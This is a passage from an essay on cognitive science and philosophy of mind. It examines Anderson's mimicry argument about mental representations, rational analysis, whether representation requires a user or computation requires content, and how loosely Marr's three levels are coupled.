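
Reaction times were central to Pylyshyn's approach. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* describes what he called relative complexity evidence, which compares how hard different inputs are. He regarded it as the main kind of evidence for choosing between programs that produce the same behaviour. If an algorithm needs more steps for one problem than for another, people who use it should generally find the first problem harder.

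Anderson's speed assumption can cancel any single comparison of this sort, but it is harder to maintain when one machine performs several tasks. Suppose the machine that stores ordinary numbers takes one second to double a number and one second to add 5 to it. The logarithmic machine can double with one addition, but to add 5 it has to convert its logarithm into a number, add 5, and convert back. To match both times, an addition must take a whole second in the first task but only part of a second in the second. A theorist could avoid this by making "add 5 to the number behind this logarithm" a single basic operation, but Pylyshyn demanded independent evidence for claims of that kind. Behaviour across many tasks can therefore count strongly against a pair of code and process that fits each task separately. It still tests the code and process together, because the comparison depends on what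 the basic operations are and how long they take.

### What Anderson allowed as a tie-breaker

Anderson claimed only that behaviour alone could not show whether the brain uses pictures or propositions. If researchers could open the brain and watch it work on one or the other, he wrote, the issue would seem to be settled. But neuroscientists had found no direct evidence of either. The main physiological evidence in the debate was that the right half of the brain does better on spatial tasks and the left half on verbal ones. Anderson replied that both halves might use propositions, with the procedures for spatial tasks on the right. He cited a 1975 experiment by Karalyn Patterson and John Bradshaw in which people compared test faces with faces they had memorised. Test faces shown on the left go directly to the right half of the brain. People did better with these when the comparison was easy,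 and better with faces shown on the right when it was hard. They had memorised the faces the same way in both cases, so the difference seems to come from what each half does with a face rather than how it stores one.

The physiological evidence has since grown, but it has not settled the dispute. In 2006 Kosslyn, William Thompson and Giorgio Ganis argued in a book that the brain states behind visual imagery are picture-like in important ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view very controversial.

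Anderson also allowed parsimony as a reason to choose between theories. A single propositional code would need only one set of laws for verbal and visual material, so finding different laws would count against it. Lynn Cooper and Peter Podgorny had reported a possible difference. People recognised polygons with 24 points as quickly as polygons with 6, whereas other work suggested that complexity slows people down when they match verbal material. Anderson was not convinced, because the altered versions of the more complex polygons had more points moved, so people could detect the change while remembering a smaller share of the shape. In his own work with Rebecca Paulson, learning more material interfered with memory for faces and for verbal descriptions in much the same way, which suggested a single code.

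His other criterion was efficiency. Programmers had extended the language LISP, which originally stored everything in lists, by adding arrays for data such as pictures and strings for data such as text. Lists could hold the same information, but using them was much slower. Anderson found this a compelling reason to expect three codes in the brain, for spatial, verbal and abstract information, although a single code would be more parsimonious. He hoped that experiments might show how many codes there are, but did not think they could show what any of the codes is like. If visual and verbal material obey different laws, that is a reason to assume two codes, but the mimicry argument then applies to each code.

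In a footnote, Anderson asked whether one could, conversely, identify the process without the representation. This case is slightly different, because one can choose a code first and then look for processes to go with it, but any description of a process has to specify the form of its input and output. Even so, two different transformations can mimic each other if the encoding and decoding around them change to compensate. It may therefore be impossible to test one process without specifying the others it works with.

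Some of Anderson's colleagues were dismayed, because they thought his result would make cognitive psychology impossible. He disagreed, because a model with many equivalents can still make false predictions, and an experiment that refutes it refutes all of them. He thought no existing model of imagery came close to explaining all the data, so building one that did would be a better use of time than deciding between pictures and propositions.

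### Rational analysis

Anderson later found another way around the problem in Marr's work. In *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990), he recalls reading *Vision* just after finishing a book on ACT*, his theory of the mechanisms of thought. Marr's advice to begin with the problem that a system solves seemed right for vision but not, at first, for memory or reasoning. Anderson changed his mind when he noticed an unstated premise in Marr's argument. Studying the problem reveals how vision works only if the problem has a largely unique best solution and something, presumably evolution, has pushed vision towards it. Both conditions might also hold for other mental abilities.

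He called the resulting method rational analysis. Anderson, in *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis*, sets out its six steps:

1. Specify the goals of the cognitive system.
2. Model the environment to which it is adapted.
3. Make minimal assumptions about the costs of computation.
4. Derive the behaviour that would be optimal under these assumptions.
5. Compare the derived behaviour with experimental results.
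6. If the predictions are wrong, revise the assumptions and repeat.

None of the steps requires a claim about how the mind represents anything.

Memory is his main example. A mind that searches its memories, like a librarian searching a catalogue, cannot be sure which one it needs. The best it can do is to consider memories in order of the probability $p$ that each is needed, and to stop when

$$p \, C_R < (1-p) \, C_P$$

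where $C_R$ is the cost of missing a memory that is needed and $C_P$ is the cost of retrieving one that is not. If missing one costs nine times as much, the search should stop when $p$ falls below 0.1.

This helps to explain a result that Anderson had used as evidence for ACT*. People learn sentences such as "The lawyer is in the park", and the more sentences they have learned about the lawyer, the longer they take to recognise any one of them. ACT* explained this by a fixed amount of activation that spreads from the concept "lawyer" and divides among the facts connected to it. In the rational analysis, each of $n$ facts about the lawyer is needed with probability $1/n$, so a larger $n$ makes each fact less likely to be needed. An experimenter can separate the number of facts from their probability by testing some facts more often than others. With four facts about the lawyer, for instance,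 asking about one of them half the time raises its probability from a quarter to a half without changing the number of facts. Anderson had run an experiment of this kind in 1976 and reported that probability was the factor that mattered.

The brain may still keep track of these probabilities by spreading activation, but other mechanisms could do the same. Anderson concluded that a single statement of goals, environment and costs is compatible with many cognitive architectures, his term for general theories of mental mechanisms such as ACT*. He suggested treating architectures as notations and choosing among them for ease of use rather than truth. He argued that his assumptions about the environment do not have "the same identifiability problems", because researchers can check them without looking inside anyone's head.

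It is hard to check a rational analysis against the environment. Anderson admitted that following people around to record when they need each memory was close to impossible, so he used data about library loans and computer files, assuming that human memory faces similar patterns of demand. A theorist who cannot measure the environment directly also has some freedom to adjust the assumed goals or environment when a prediction fails, much as an imagery theorist could adjust the process. And rational analysis predicts behaviour without answering the original question about pictures and propositions. Anderson himself later returned to mechanisms. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that the opposition between rational analysis and theories of mechanism has disappeared, and gives ACT-R, the successor to ACT*, as its example.

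## Can there be a representation that nothing uses, or a computation without representations?

Anderson's argument was only about what behaviour can reveal, but some philosophers make claims about what representations and computations are. Some hold that a state represents something only because some process uses it, which would be true even for an observer who could watch every neuron. Others hold that a process is a computation only if it works on representations. Both claims are disputed.

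A tree grows a wide ring in a good year and a narrow one in a drought, so its trunk contains a record of the weather that a researcher can read centuries later. It is not obvious whether the rings represented the weather before anyone looked at them.

### Does a representation need a user?

In *Fundamental Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, the psychologist Stephen Palmer (1978) described representation as a relation between two worlds, one of which models some aspects of the other. Suppose that lines on paper stand for boxes, with longer lines for taller boxes, and that the heavier boxes happen to have thicker lines. On Palmer's account, the operations that a system can perform on the lines help determine what they represent. If the system can only compare lengths, the lines represent which box is taller, but nothing about weight. They also don't represent that one box is twice as tall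 as another, even if its line is twice as long. If the system can also measure length or compare thickness, the same lines represent more.

Palmer and Kimchi, in *The Information Processing Approach to Cognition*, later defined a representation as a surrogate that a system uses for part of the world and that preserves that part's structure. They also asked where the code linking the surrogate to the world comes from. Paul Revere and his partner agreed that one lantern in the church window would mean that British troops were coming by land, and two by sea. The opposite code would have worked just as well, and so would cannon shots. No one agrees on a code for neurons, but Palmer and Kimchi suggested that evolution and learning establish one by keeping the interpretations that lead to good outcomes. If so, what a brain state means depends on what happens when the animal acts on it.

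In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Nicholas Shea (2018) argues that the content of a representation, meaning what it is about, must depend on how inputs produce it, how it interacts with other representations and what behaviour results. One of his examples is the rat's hippocampus, which contains cells that each fire when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, so the relations among the cells match the layout of the surroundings. For Shea, this match can give the cells their content only if the rat's brain uses it, for example by activating a chain of cells to plan a route.

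Honeybee dances show that a set of signals can share a structure with what they represent without anything using that shared structure. A bee that has found nectar dances for longer the further away the nectar is, so the possible dances have the same order as the possible distances. But a bee that follows one dance doesn't need to compare it with others. Each dance represents a distance because it correlates with distance and other bees act on it, and the order of the dances plays no part in this.

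Part of the disagreement is about the word. Rosa Cao (2022), in *What are representations for?*, distinguishes at least four notions of representation:

- a thought or experience that a person can introspect
- a pattern of neural activity that varies with something of interest to the researcher
- anything that plays a certain functional role, such as carrying information for a user
- a scheme that maps a class of contents to a class of physical configurations

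Marr's definition belongs with the last of these. A numeral system that nobody uses is still a scheme, and a neuron's activity can vary with the brightness of a light whether or not anything responds to the neuron. Only the functional notion, by definition, rules out a representation that nothing uses.

We still have good reason to want the functional notion, because representations can be wrong. In *Use and usability*, a review co-written by Cao, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) imagine a face-detecting brain region that responds identically to a face and to an electrical outlet that looks like one. If the region represents whatever it carries information about, it represents "a face or a face-like outlet" and is never mistaken. Its response to the outlet is an error only if we assume a task, such as spotting other people. Similarly, someone who puts on glasses that flip the image will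 reach to the wrong side of a cup, even though their visual system carries as much information about the cup's location as before.

Tree rings fail this test. If caterpillars strip a tree in a wet year, it grows a narrow ring. A researcher who infers a drought from the ring is mistaken, but the error is only the researcher's, because nothing in the tree relies on the ring to indicate the weather.

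It would be too strict, however, to require that something actually uses a representation on every occasion. A person may remember a phone number for a minute and then not need it, and a road map in a drawer is still a map. Baker and colleagues therefore separate information that a system uses from information that is merely in a usable format. Like explicitness, usability depends on the user, so an encrypted file represents its original contents only for someone who has the key. (An engineer may also decode information from a neural network that the network itself never uses.)

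### Can resemblance do the work instead?

In *The role of representation in computation*, O'Brien and Opie (2008) argue that some representations owe their content to their own physical properties. The mercury in a thermometer rises with the temperature, and distances on a road map match distances on the ground. O'Brien and Opie call this structural resemblance, meaning that physical relations within one thing match relations within another.

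Their main example is a block hanging from a spring. If someone pulls the block down and lets go, its distance $x$ from the resting position obeys

$$m\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} + c\frac{dx}{dt} + kx = 0$$

where $m$ is the mass of the block, $c$ measures friction and $k$ is the strength of the spring. The current $I$ in a simple electric circuit obeys an equation of the same form:

$$L\frac{d^2I}{dt^2} + R\frac{dI}{dt} + \frac{1}{C}I = 0$$

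Here $L$, $R$ and $C$ describe the circuit's coil, resistor and capacitor. With the right components, the current rises and falls just as the block does, so an engineer can measure the current to predict where the block will be. The circuit doesn't calculate anything in the process. If the engineer adds a differentiator, a component whose output is proportional to the rate of change of its input, the circuit also gives the block's velocity. The differentiator responds to the same pattern of current that resembles the block's motion. O'Brien and Opie conclude that in analog devices like this one, the properties that give a representation its content also drive the process.

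A digital computer would model the block in small steps of time $\Delta t$, using the velocity $v$:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + v_n\,\Delta t$$

$$v_{n+1} = v_n\left(1 - \frac{c\,\Delta t}{m}\right) - x_n\frac{k\,\Delta t}{m}$$

With $m = k = 1$, $c = 0.2$ and $\Delta t = 0.1$, a block that starts at rest at $-2$ has a velocity of 0.2 after one step and a position of $-1.98$ after two. The voltages that stand for $-1.98$ do not resemble a block in any way that matters to the calculation. O'Brien and Opie accept that digital symbols get their meaning by convention, and that the results make sense only because the program has suitable rules. They give meaning an indirect role, since programmers derive the rules from an equation whose symbols stand for mass, friction and so on. Their account is therefore an alternative to accounts based on use, but only for analog representations.

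Even there, resemblance seems too common to be enough for representation. Oron Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, reports two well-known objections: a system that shares its structure with one thing shares it with many others, and resemblance is symmetric, while representation is not. The circuit resembles a gently swinging pendulum as much as it resembles the block. The block also resembles the circuit, so an engineer could watch the block to predict the current. The circuit is a model of the block because someone uses it as one.

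O'Brien and Opie partly concede this when they describe an analog computer as a device designed to exploit an analogy. Artiga (2026) includes the same idea in his definition of structuralism, the view that structural representations are a distinctive kind because a system uses or exploits a correspondence to accomplish a task. This requirement may be easy to meet, since Morgan (2013) argues that even plants have structural representations. But it makes resemblance and use parts of one account rather than competing accounts.

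So a weaker version of "representation cannot be divorced from process" still holds. The resemblance between a tree's rings and the weather would exist even if nobody ever cut down the tree, and a researcher can discover a resemblance of this kind in a brain without knowing what the brain does with it. But a state resembles or correlates with many things, and its use is needed to select which of them it represents and to explain how it could be wrong. A claim about what the system itself represents is therefore partly a claim about its processes, though it may be enough to know which relations those processes respond to without knowing the whole algorithm.

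### Which function does a logic gate compute?

The converse claim is easiest to assess with a small electronic device that has two inputs and one output. The output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. Computer engineers usually read one voltage as 1 and the other as 0, but they can choose which is which.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | Reading high as 1 | Reading high as 0 |
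|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | High | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| High, low | Low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| Low, high | Low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

Some electrical devices output a high voltage when both inputs are high and a low voltage otherwise. If high means 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device computes the logical function AND. If high means 0, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so it computes OR. The voltages are the same either way. Mark Sprevak used such cases in 2010 to defend what he called the received view, that a physical process is a computation only if it has representational content. Joe Dewhurst explains that Sprevak meant content in a very thin sense, in which a state is about something but need not belong to a thinking agent.

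Shagrir's version is harder to dismiss as one pattern described under two names. His device distinguishes three ranges of voltage: low (0 to 3 volts), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If medium and low voltages both stand for 0, the device computes AND. If medium and high voltages both stand for 1, it computes OR. The two readings differ in which physical states they treat as the same, as well as in how they label them.

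What the medium voltage stands for can determine whether a machine is an adder. Suppose a second device gives a high output if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. When both devices receive two high inputs, the first gives a high voltage and the second a medium one. If medium stands for 0, the pair of outputs is 10, the binary numeral for two, and the two devices together add single binary digits. If medium stands for 1, the pair is 11, each device is an OR gate, and the machine isn't an adder.

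Shagrir infers that something beyond the machine's internal physics must determine which computation it performs in a given setting, and he thinks this is the content of its states. A change in content changes the computation only if it changes which voltages share a content. If low and medium voltages stand for apples and high ones for oranges, the three-range device computes AND, and it still does if low and medium voltages stand for green and high ones for red.

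Gualtiero Piccinini (2008), in *Computation without Representation*, argues that we can identify computational states by their functions within a mechanism, without mentioning what they represent. He answers the problem of the gates by looking at the wider mechanism. Suppose the output of Shagrir's device controls an arm that moves only when the voltage is high. Low and medium voltages then have the same effect, so the device computes AND, whatever its states represent.

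Shagrir objects that the arm might move a little at medium voltage and a lot at high voltage. We would then have to decide whether a small movement counts as no movement or as a large one. Looking at what the arm reaches may only raise the same question. He also describes a device in which content and function conflict. Its medium and high outputs stand for oranges and its low outputs for apples, but the arm moves only at high voltage. To explain how the device sorts fruit, we would treat it as an OR gate, but to explain how it moves the arm, we would treat it as an AND gate. Since vision scientists try to explain tasks defined by content, such as detecting edges, Shagrir thinks that content determines which computation the device performs when the two conflict.

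The fruit example is less convincing if use helps to determine content. Shagrir stipulates that a medium output stands for an orange, but it is hard to see why it would if nothing ever treats a medium output differently from a low one. If something does, Piccinini can cite that process as part of the wider mechanism. Shagrir anticipates such a reply and says that content that can be analysed in terms of function is still content. That seems right, but it leaves the two sides little to disagree about except whether to use the word "content".

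Dimitri Coelho Mollo avoids the choice between AND and OR by identifying the computation with the full pattern of three voltages. Shagrir points out that, on this view, two sensors that do the same job by computing AND would perform different computations if one of them happened to have a third voltage range. Coelho Mollo accepts this drawback, but an engineer who replaced one sensor with the other would probably say that both perform the same computation.

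Computation therefore still depends partly on representation, but more on its format than on its meaning. We can describe what the device does with voltages without mentioning representations. To say that it computes AND, or that it adds, we must also say which physical states count as the same for the computation. The device alone does not determine this, but its surroundings may, without any appeal to content beyond the facts about use that help to determine content.

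### The steam engine's governor

Tim van Gelder proposed in 1995 that a system can control its behaviour without representations or computation. His example was the governor that James Watt used to keep a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine's flywheel turns a spindle with two hinged, weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. Watt's governor does not follow the sequence of steps that an engineer might design into such a device, which would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction, adjust the valve and start again.

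In a simple model, the angle $\theta$ between each arm and the spindle obeys

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = \omega^2 \sin\theta\cos\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

where $\omega$ is the speed of the spindle, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $l$ is the length of the arms and $r$ measures friction. At a constant speed fast enough to lift them, the arms settle where

$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{l\omega^2}$$

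Arms half a metre long settle at about 60 degrees when the spindle turns 60 times a minute, and at about 69 degrees when it turns 70 times.

Van Gelder denied that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. He argued that a correlation is not enough for representation, and this one is exact only when the engine runs steadily, because the arms take time to swing when the speed changes. The arms and the speed also affect each other at every moment. In his view, equations describe this mutual influence, and talk of representation adds nothing.

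William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle does represent the speed, because it stands in for the speed in controlling the valve. Tonneau, reviewing William Ramsey's book on representation, traces the dispute to different concepts of representation. Tonneau also warns against concepts so loose that a stomach would count as representing mathematical functions just because mathematics can describe digestion.

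Bechtel's concept is stricter than that. The governor's function is to keep the engine's speed steady, and it does this using the angle of its arms, which varies with the speed. The angle can also be wrong. If the belt between the flywheel and the spindle slips, the arms drop while the flywheel is still turning fast, the valve opens and the engine races. The valve is then set for the speed that normally goes with that angle, not for the engine's actual speed. By the standards that tree rings failed, the angle is a representation, though a very simple one.

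The equations could predict the same accident if someone added a term for the slipping belt. So van Gelder is right that we can specify how the governor works without mentioning representations, but Bechtel is also right that it has one. Even if van Gelder were right that it has none, the governor would not be an example of computation without representations, because he denied that it computes anything.

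## Are the three levels independent of one another?

Even if researchers have to study a representation together with the process that uses it, the pair might still be independent of the task above and the hardware below. Marr (1982) thought the pair was partly independent. He called the levels "coupled, but only loosely", meaning that the task and the hardware both influence the choice of algorithm, but each level leaves many options open and raises issues fairly independent of the other two. He inferred that some phenomena can be explained at only one or two levels, and that people who try to relate perception to physiology often look at the wrong level.

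Someone who stares at a light bulb and then looks away goes on seeing a patch in the shape of the bulb. Marr put such afterimages down mainly to the physical mechanisms of vision. He said the same of the fact that people can match any colour with a mixture of three primary lights, which follows mostly from their having three types of cone, the light-sensitive cells for colour. Let $\mathbf{t}$ list the responses of the three cone types to some colour, and let $\mathbf{p}_1$, $\mathbf{p}_2$ and $\mathbf{p}_3$ list their responses to one unit of each primary. A match requires amounts $a$, $b$ and $c$ such that

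$$a\,\mathbf{p}_1 + b\,\mathbf{p}_2 + c\,\mathbf{p}_3 = \mathbf{t}$$

These are three equations in three unknowns, so suitable primaries always give a solution. (If an amount comes out negative, one adds that primary to the other side of the match.) The example is less clear-cut than Marr suggested, though, because the same reasoning applies to a camera with three kinds of sensor. The number of cone types is a physical fact about the eye, but it also explains why the eye represents a colour by three numbers, which is a fact about representation.

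Marr contrasted these cases with the Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube that people see first in one orientation and then in another. He accepted that part of the explanation must be a network in the brain with two stable states. But he thought few people would accept an explanation that didn't mention that the flat drawing has two plausible interpretations as a solid object. A physiologist could describe the network in full and still not explain why its two states correspond to those two interpretations.

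### How independent did Marr think they were?

Critics often attack a stronger claim than loose coupling, and Marr gave them some reason to. In a 1976 memo, he and Poggio called their four levels "nearly independent", which is one source of the stronger reading. But their next sentence adds that the choice of algorithm depends on both the problem and the available mechanisms.

Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, gave the example of the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into waves of different frequencies. Someone with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers will use the Fast Fourier Transform, a step-by-step algorithm, while someone with a laser and photographic plates will use an optical method that works on the whole image at once. The mathematical theory is the same in both cases, but the equipment largely determines the algorithm.

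In the imaginary conversation that ends *Vision*, an objector asks whether the levels are really independent, and Marr answers "Not really". He says the algorithm depends heavily on the computational theory and also on the hardware. Nerve fibres can grow individually in three dimensions, so a brain has roughly ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells. A conventional computer of the time had about as many connections as gates, so parallel algorithms suited it less well than they suit brains. Marr still calls only the computational level "rather independent", because, he argues, the task alone determines it.

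The objector still objects that if one theory of a process is far better than another, but networks of neurons can easily carry out only the worse one, work on the better one is wasted. Marr replies that such a case has probably already arisen with shape from shading, the task of working out a surface's shape from how its brightness varies. Berthold Horn derived equations for the task, which a computer could solve in simple cases. Marr suspects that neurons cannot solve them, and that people, who are not very good at the task, rely on cruder assumptions that are often false. He still thinks Horn's work was worthwhile as background for working out the cruder version.

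This is a larger concession than Marr seems to have noticed. Horn's equations and the cruder version don't always give the same answer for the same image, so they are different functions, and which function a system computes is a question for the computational level. If neurons can manage only the cruder one, the task does not determine the computational theory by itself. (Limits on time and memory raise the same difficulty.)

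### What follows from many possible realisations?

In *On levels*, the psychologist Morton (1983) stated the logical part of Marr's position, that specifications at a higher level never entail particular ones at a lower level. Morton was commenting on an argument that a true theory of a language's grammar would not specify the algorithm people use to process sentences. Sorting is a simpler example. The task of putting a list in order does not determine whether a program swaps neighbouring items repeatedly (bubble sort) or sorts small groups and merges them (merge sort).

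This independence runs in only one direction. The levels are loosely coupled in the logical sense that a higher level does not determine the one below it. But anyone who has a complete description of bubble sort and knows what the symbols stand for can prove that it sorts lists. An algorithm therefore determines what a system computes, though not why the system should compute it. A physical description, together with a code for interpreting it, determines even more.

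Some of Marr's readers went further and concluded that, because the same algorithm can run on many machines, neuroscience is irrelevant to finding out which algorithms the mind uses. Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski objected in 1988, for a reason much like the one Chater and Oaksford later gave. One can describe an algorithm without mentioning neurons, but facts about neurons may still help to show whether the brain uses it. Churchland and Sejnowski thought that the independence of algorithms from hardware would be useful later, when somebody knows how the brain works and wants to build other machines that work the same way.

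Their objection applies only to people who treat Morton's logical claim as advice about research, not to the claim itself. Marr sometimes came close to treating it that way. He told his objector that theorists should first make sure their representations and algorithms are sensible, robust and supported by experiments on perception, and only then "delve into the neurophysiology".

Piccinini makes the stronger claim, in the blog post *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, that there is no neat separation between the algorithmic and implementation levels, only more or less detailed descriptions of the intermediate steps. Piccinini argues that not every algorithm runs on every machine, so a theorist who wants to describe the steps a system actually takes needs to know what its components are, what they can do and how they are organised. The exception is a universal computer, which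 can run any algorithm if it has enough memory, but the theorist would have to examine the machine to find out that it was universal.

The premise is correct, and it shows that the hardware limits the choice of algorithm, but not that it leaves only one choice. A pocket calculator cannot run the optical Fourier transform, but its chip could add from the left or from the right. Marr had already accepted that there are such limits when he said that the algorithm depends on the hardware, so on this point he and Piccinini differ mainly in how tight they expect the limits to be.

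### Broadbent and the connectionists

In *A question of levels* (1985), Broadbent accepted that memory is probably distributed, but he assigned distributed memory to the implementation level. According to Rumelhart and McClelland, he held that the proper level for psychology is the computational one, and that their network therefore did not compete with existing psychological theories.

One of those theories was Morton's logogen model of word recognition. A logogen is a detector for a single word, which collects evidence from sight, sound and context until it has enough to respond. People recognise a word more easily if they have met it recently, but the benefit can shrink if the word reappears in another form, such as in print after they heard it. To explain this, theorists had begun to give each word several logogens, and Rumelhart and McClelland asked whether a word might have "two and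 a half". In the network, a word produces a pattern of activity across many units, and learning strengthens that pattern. Anything that changes the pattern, such as a new typeface or context, should reduce the benefit, so theorists don't have to decide how many detectors a word has.

Broadbent also argued that a system with separate stores can compute anything a distributed system can. Rumelhart and McClelland accepted this but thought it was too weak to matter. They said Broadbent had overlooked Marr's middle level, the algorithmic one. Two sorting programs may produce identical lists and still take very different amounts of time. To sort 1,000 items, bubble sort may need as many as 499,500 comparisons, while merge sort needs fewer than 9,000. Psychologists measure how long people take, what they find hard and how they fail under noise, all of which depend on the algorithm.

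Rumelhart and McClelland thought most of their critics had a different objection in mind. According to this objection, the logogen model is like a program in Pascal, a high-level programming language, and the network is like the low-level assembly code that a compiler produces from it. Both are algorithms, but the first is easier to read, so there is no reason to bother with the second. Rumelhart and McClelland replied that the two versions match exactly only because the compiler produced one from the other. Someone who writes directly in assembly code can produce a program that corresponds to no Pascal program, and no compiler guarantees that the brain's procedures can be described exactly in terms of logogens.

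They preferred a comparison with physics. Newton's mechanics is simpler to use than quantum theory and agrees with it about most everyday objects, but it is an approximation, and the deeper theory explains when it fails. They expected logogens to be a similarly convenient approximation to what happens in the network.

The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a higher-level description has to be exact. Mark Blokpoel proposed that the lower level should implement the higher-level function exactly, and Cooper and Peebles argue against this in their reply, *On the Relation Between Marr's Levels*. Under a strict rule, the computational theory of a cash register that can display only six digits could not be addition. It would have to be addition for totals up to 9,999.99 and an error message above that, which brings a fact about the display into the theory of the task. Cooper and Peebles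 object that this overcomplicates the computational level and blurs what each level is for.

But if the match only has to be approximate, evidence about the lower level can correct the higher one, just as quantum theory corrects Newtonian mechanics. Rumelhart and McClelland accepted this, writing that no level of description is independent of the others, and that an algorithm becomes less plausible if it has to store more separate events than the brain has synapses. To keep his classification, Broadbent would have had to show that the network and the logogen model always make the same predictions. Such models may still be rivals, even though both sides agreed that it would be hard to find evidence to distinguish them.

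McClamrock thought the argument over which theories belonged at the algorithmic level was pointless. He says Broadbent placed the traditional theories at that level, whereas Rumelhart and McClelland say Broadbent placed them at the computational level. Broadbent recognised only two levels, so "the level above implementation" could mean either.

### How many levels are there?

McClamrock traces the confusion to the use of "level" for two different ideas. One is grain, or how finely a description divides a system into parts. The other is context, or how much a description depends on a part's role in the whole. In an old car engine, an air valve above the fuel jets is a choke, and the same valve below them is a throttle. Calling it a choke rather than a valve adds context without changing the grain, while listing its plate, spindle and spring makes the grain finer.

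Moving from Marr's computational level to the algorithmic level changes both how finely a description divides a process and whether it treats the symbols as having meaning. "The register adds two prices" describes one operation and refers to numbers. "It adds the digits in the right-hand column and carries" describes several smaller operations and treats the numerals as marks with no meaning. McClamrock points out that the two changes need not occur together. Assembly code translates machine code almost one instruction at a time, so it divides the process just as finely, but it shows whether a given number is a command or data.

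The levels can be independent in two ways. Many arrangements of parts can do the same job, so a theory of addition doesn't determine the mechanism of a cash register, however much one knows about addition. The same part can also do different jobs in different places, so an investigator who examines a valve alone can't tell whether it is a choke. This second kind of independence disappears when the investigator looks at the rest of the engine.

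If levels are a matter of grain, how many a system has is an empirical question, and there is no obvious reason to expect three. Piccinini gives the example of a computer, whose processor contains an arithmetic unit, which contains logic circuits, which contain gates. Like McClamrock, he thinks Marr's three questions apply to each of these. He says a brain likewise contains systems, areas, networks and neurons. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, a 2026 paper on research into the physical traces of memories, adds that this picture of nested parts can mislead, because circuits and networks in the brain overlap and cut across levels of size.

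Marr's collaborators did not keep to three either.

| 1976, Marr and Poggio | 1982, Marr | 2012, Poggio |
|---|---|---|
| | | Evolution |
| | | Learning and development |
| Computation | Computational theory | Computation |
| Algorithms | Representation and algorithm | Algorithms |
| Mechanisms | Hardware implementation | Wetware, hardware, circuits and components |
| Hardware | | |

In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, Poggio (2012) added learning to Marr's levels because describing how a system learns may be deeper and more useful than describing what it has learned. He added evolution because something must have produced the ability to learn. With the paper, he printed comments from two colleagues who doubted that these were levels in Marr's sense. Keith Nishihara suggested that learning has its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms. Joel Leibo asked whether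 evolution was just another learning algorithm. Poggio admitted that any complete list is arbitrary.

The neuroscientist Jonathan Pillow treats the variety of lists as evidence against the whole scheme. In *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework* (2024), he asks where to put recurrent neural networks. Activity in these networks feeds back into the network, and neuroscientists now often use them as models of the brain. Some researchers have placed them at the computational level. Pillow thinks Marr would have disagreed, since Marr complained that people had long mistaken a program that performs a task for a theory of the task. Pillow himself can see a case for any of the three levels, depending on how one frames the problem, and says such debates rarely produce a meaningful answer.

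These arguments count against assigning each piece of research to one of Marr's levels, but they are much weaker against the claim that the levels are loosely coupled. We can ask what function a recurrent network computes, what procedure its activity follows and what physical device runs it. The answers will differ, even though the term "recurrent network" doesn't refer specifically to the function, the procedure or the device.

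### What would be lost by merging the levels?

Some philosophers think the questions themselves are less distinct than this. Mechanists hold that explaining something a brain does means describing the parts responsible, their activities and their organisation. According to Shagrir and Bechtel's *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, Piccinini and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that Marr's computational and algorithmic levels are best understood as sketches of a mechanism. A sketch leaves out some of the mechanism's structure. It limits which components could fill the gaps, and the available components limit the sketch in return. Filling the gaps produces a full explanation.

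Mechanists can accept Marr's view that the levels are logically independent, because a sketch that several mechanisms could complete does not logically depend on any one of them. But they reject the idea that the higher levels can explain anything completely without the lower ones. Shagrir and Bechtel reply that describing the components cannot supply the "why" of the computational level, because that "why" lies partly in the system's surroundings.

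Marr's theory of edge detection is their main example. Suppose the brightness along a row of points in an image is 10, 10, 12, 18, 20, 20. The differences between neighbours are 0, 2, 6, 2, 0, and the differences between those are 2, 4, −4, −2. The change of sign, from 4 to −4, marks the place where brightness rises most steeply. Marr thought that early vision blurs the image slightly and then finds such places with a two-dimensional version of this calculation. A physiologist might trace the wiring and confirm that cells compute these second differences, but that would not show that the cells detect edges. The cells detect edges only because sharp changes in reflected light often occur at the boundaries of objects, which is a fact about the world. Marr said that theorists had no right to call the sign changes edges until they could say why.

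Bechtel and Shagrir defend the middle level too, against those who think that a full account of the neurons would make it redundant. Rearranging a system's parts can change what it produces, even though replacing them with different parts in the same arrangement can leave the result unchanged. Engineers and biologists therefore look for design principles, patterns of organisation that work in the same way across many implementations. In one such pattern, two components inhibit each other. John Tyson and his collaborators found it often in the gene networks of cells, and showed that it can act as a switch that needs a strong input to turn on but stays on until the input falls much lower.

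A simple model shows how the pattern produces two stable states, the property that Marr thought the Necker cube required. Let $x$ and $y$ be the activity of the two components, and let $a$ be the activity each would have if the other were silent. The components come to rest when

$$x = \frac{a}{1+y^2} \qquad y = \frac{a}{1+x^2}$$

If $a$ is 2.5, the system has two stable states, one with $x = 2$ and $y = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and the other with the values exchanged. If $a$ is less than 2, there is only one resting state, in which $x$ and $y$ are equal, and the switch disappears. The equations apply equally to genes and to groups of neurons, so someone can explain the switch without knowing what the components are made of, but has to know whether they are active enough for the explanation to apply. This is a good example of loose coupling, because the hardware determines the value of $a$, but all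 that matters is whether that value is above or below 2.

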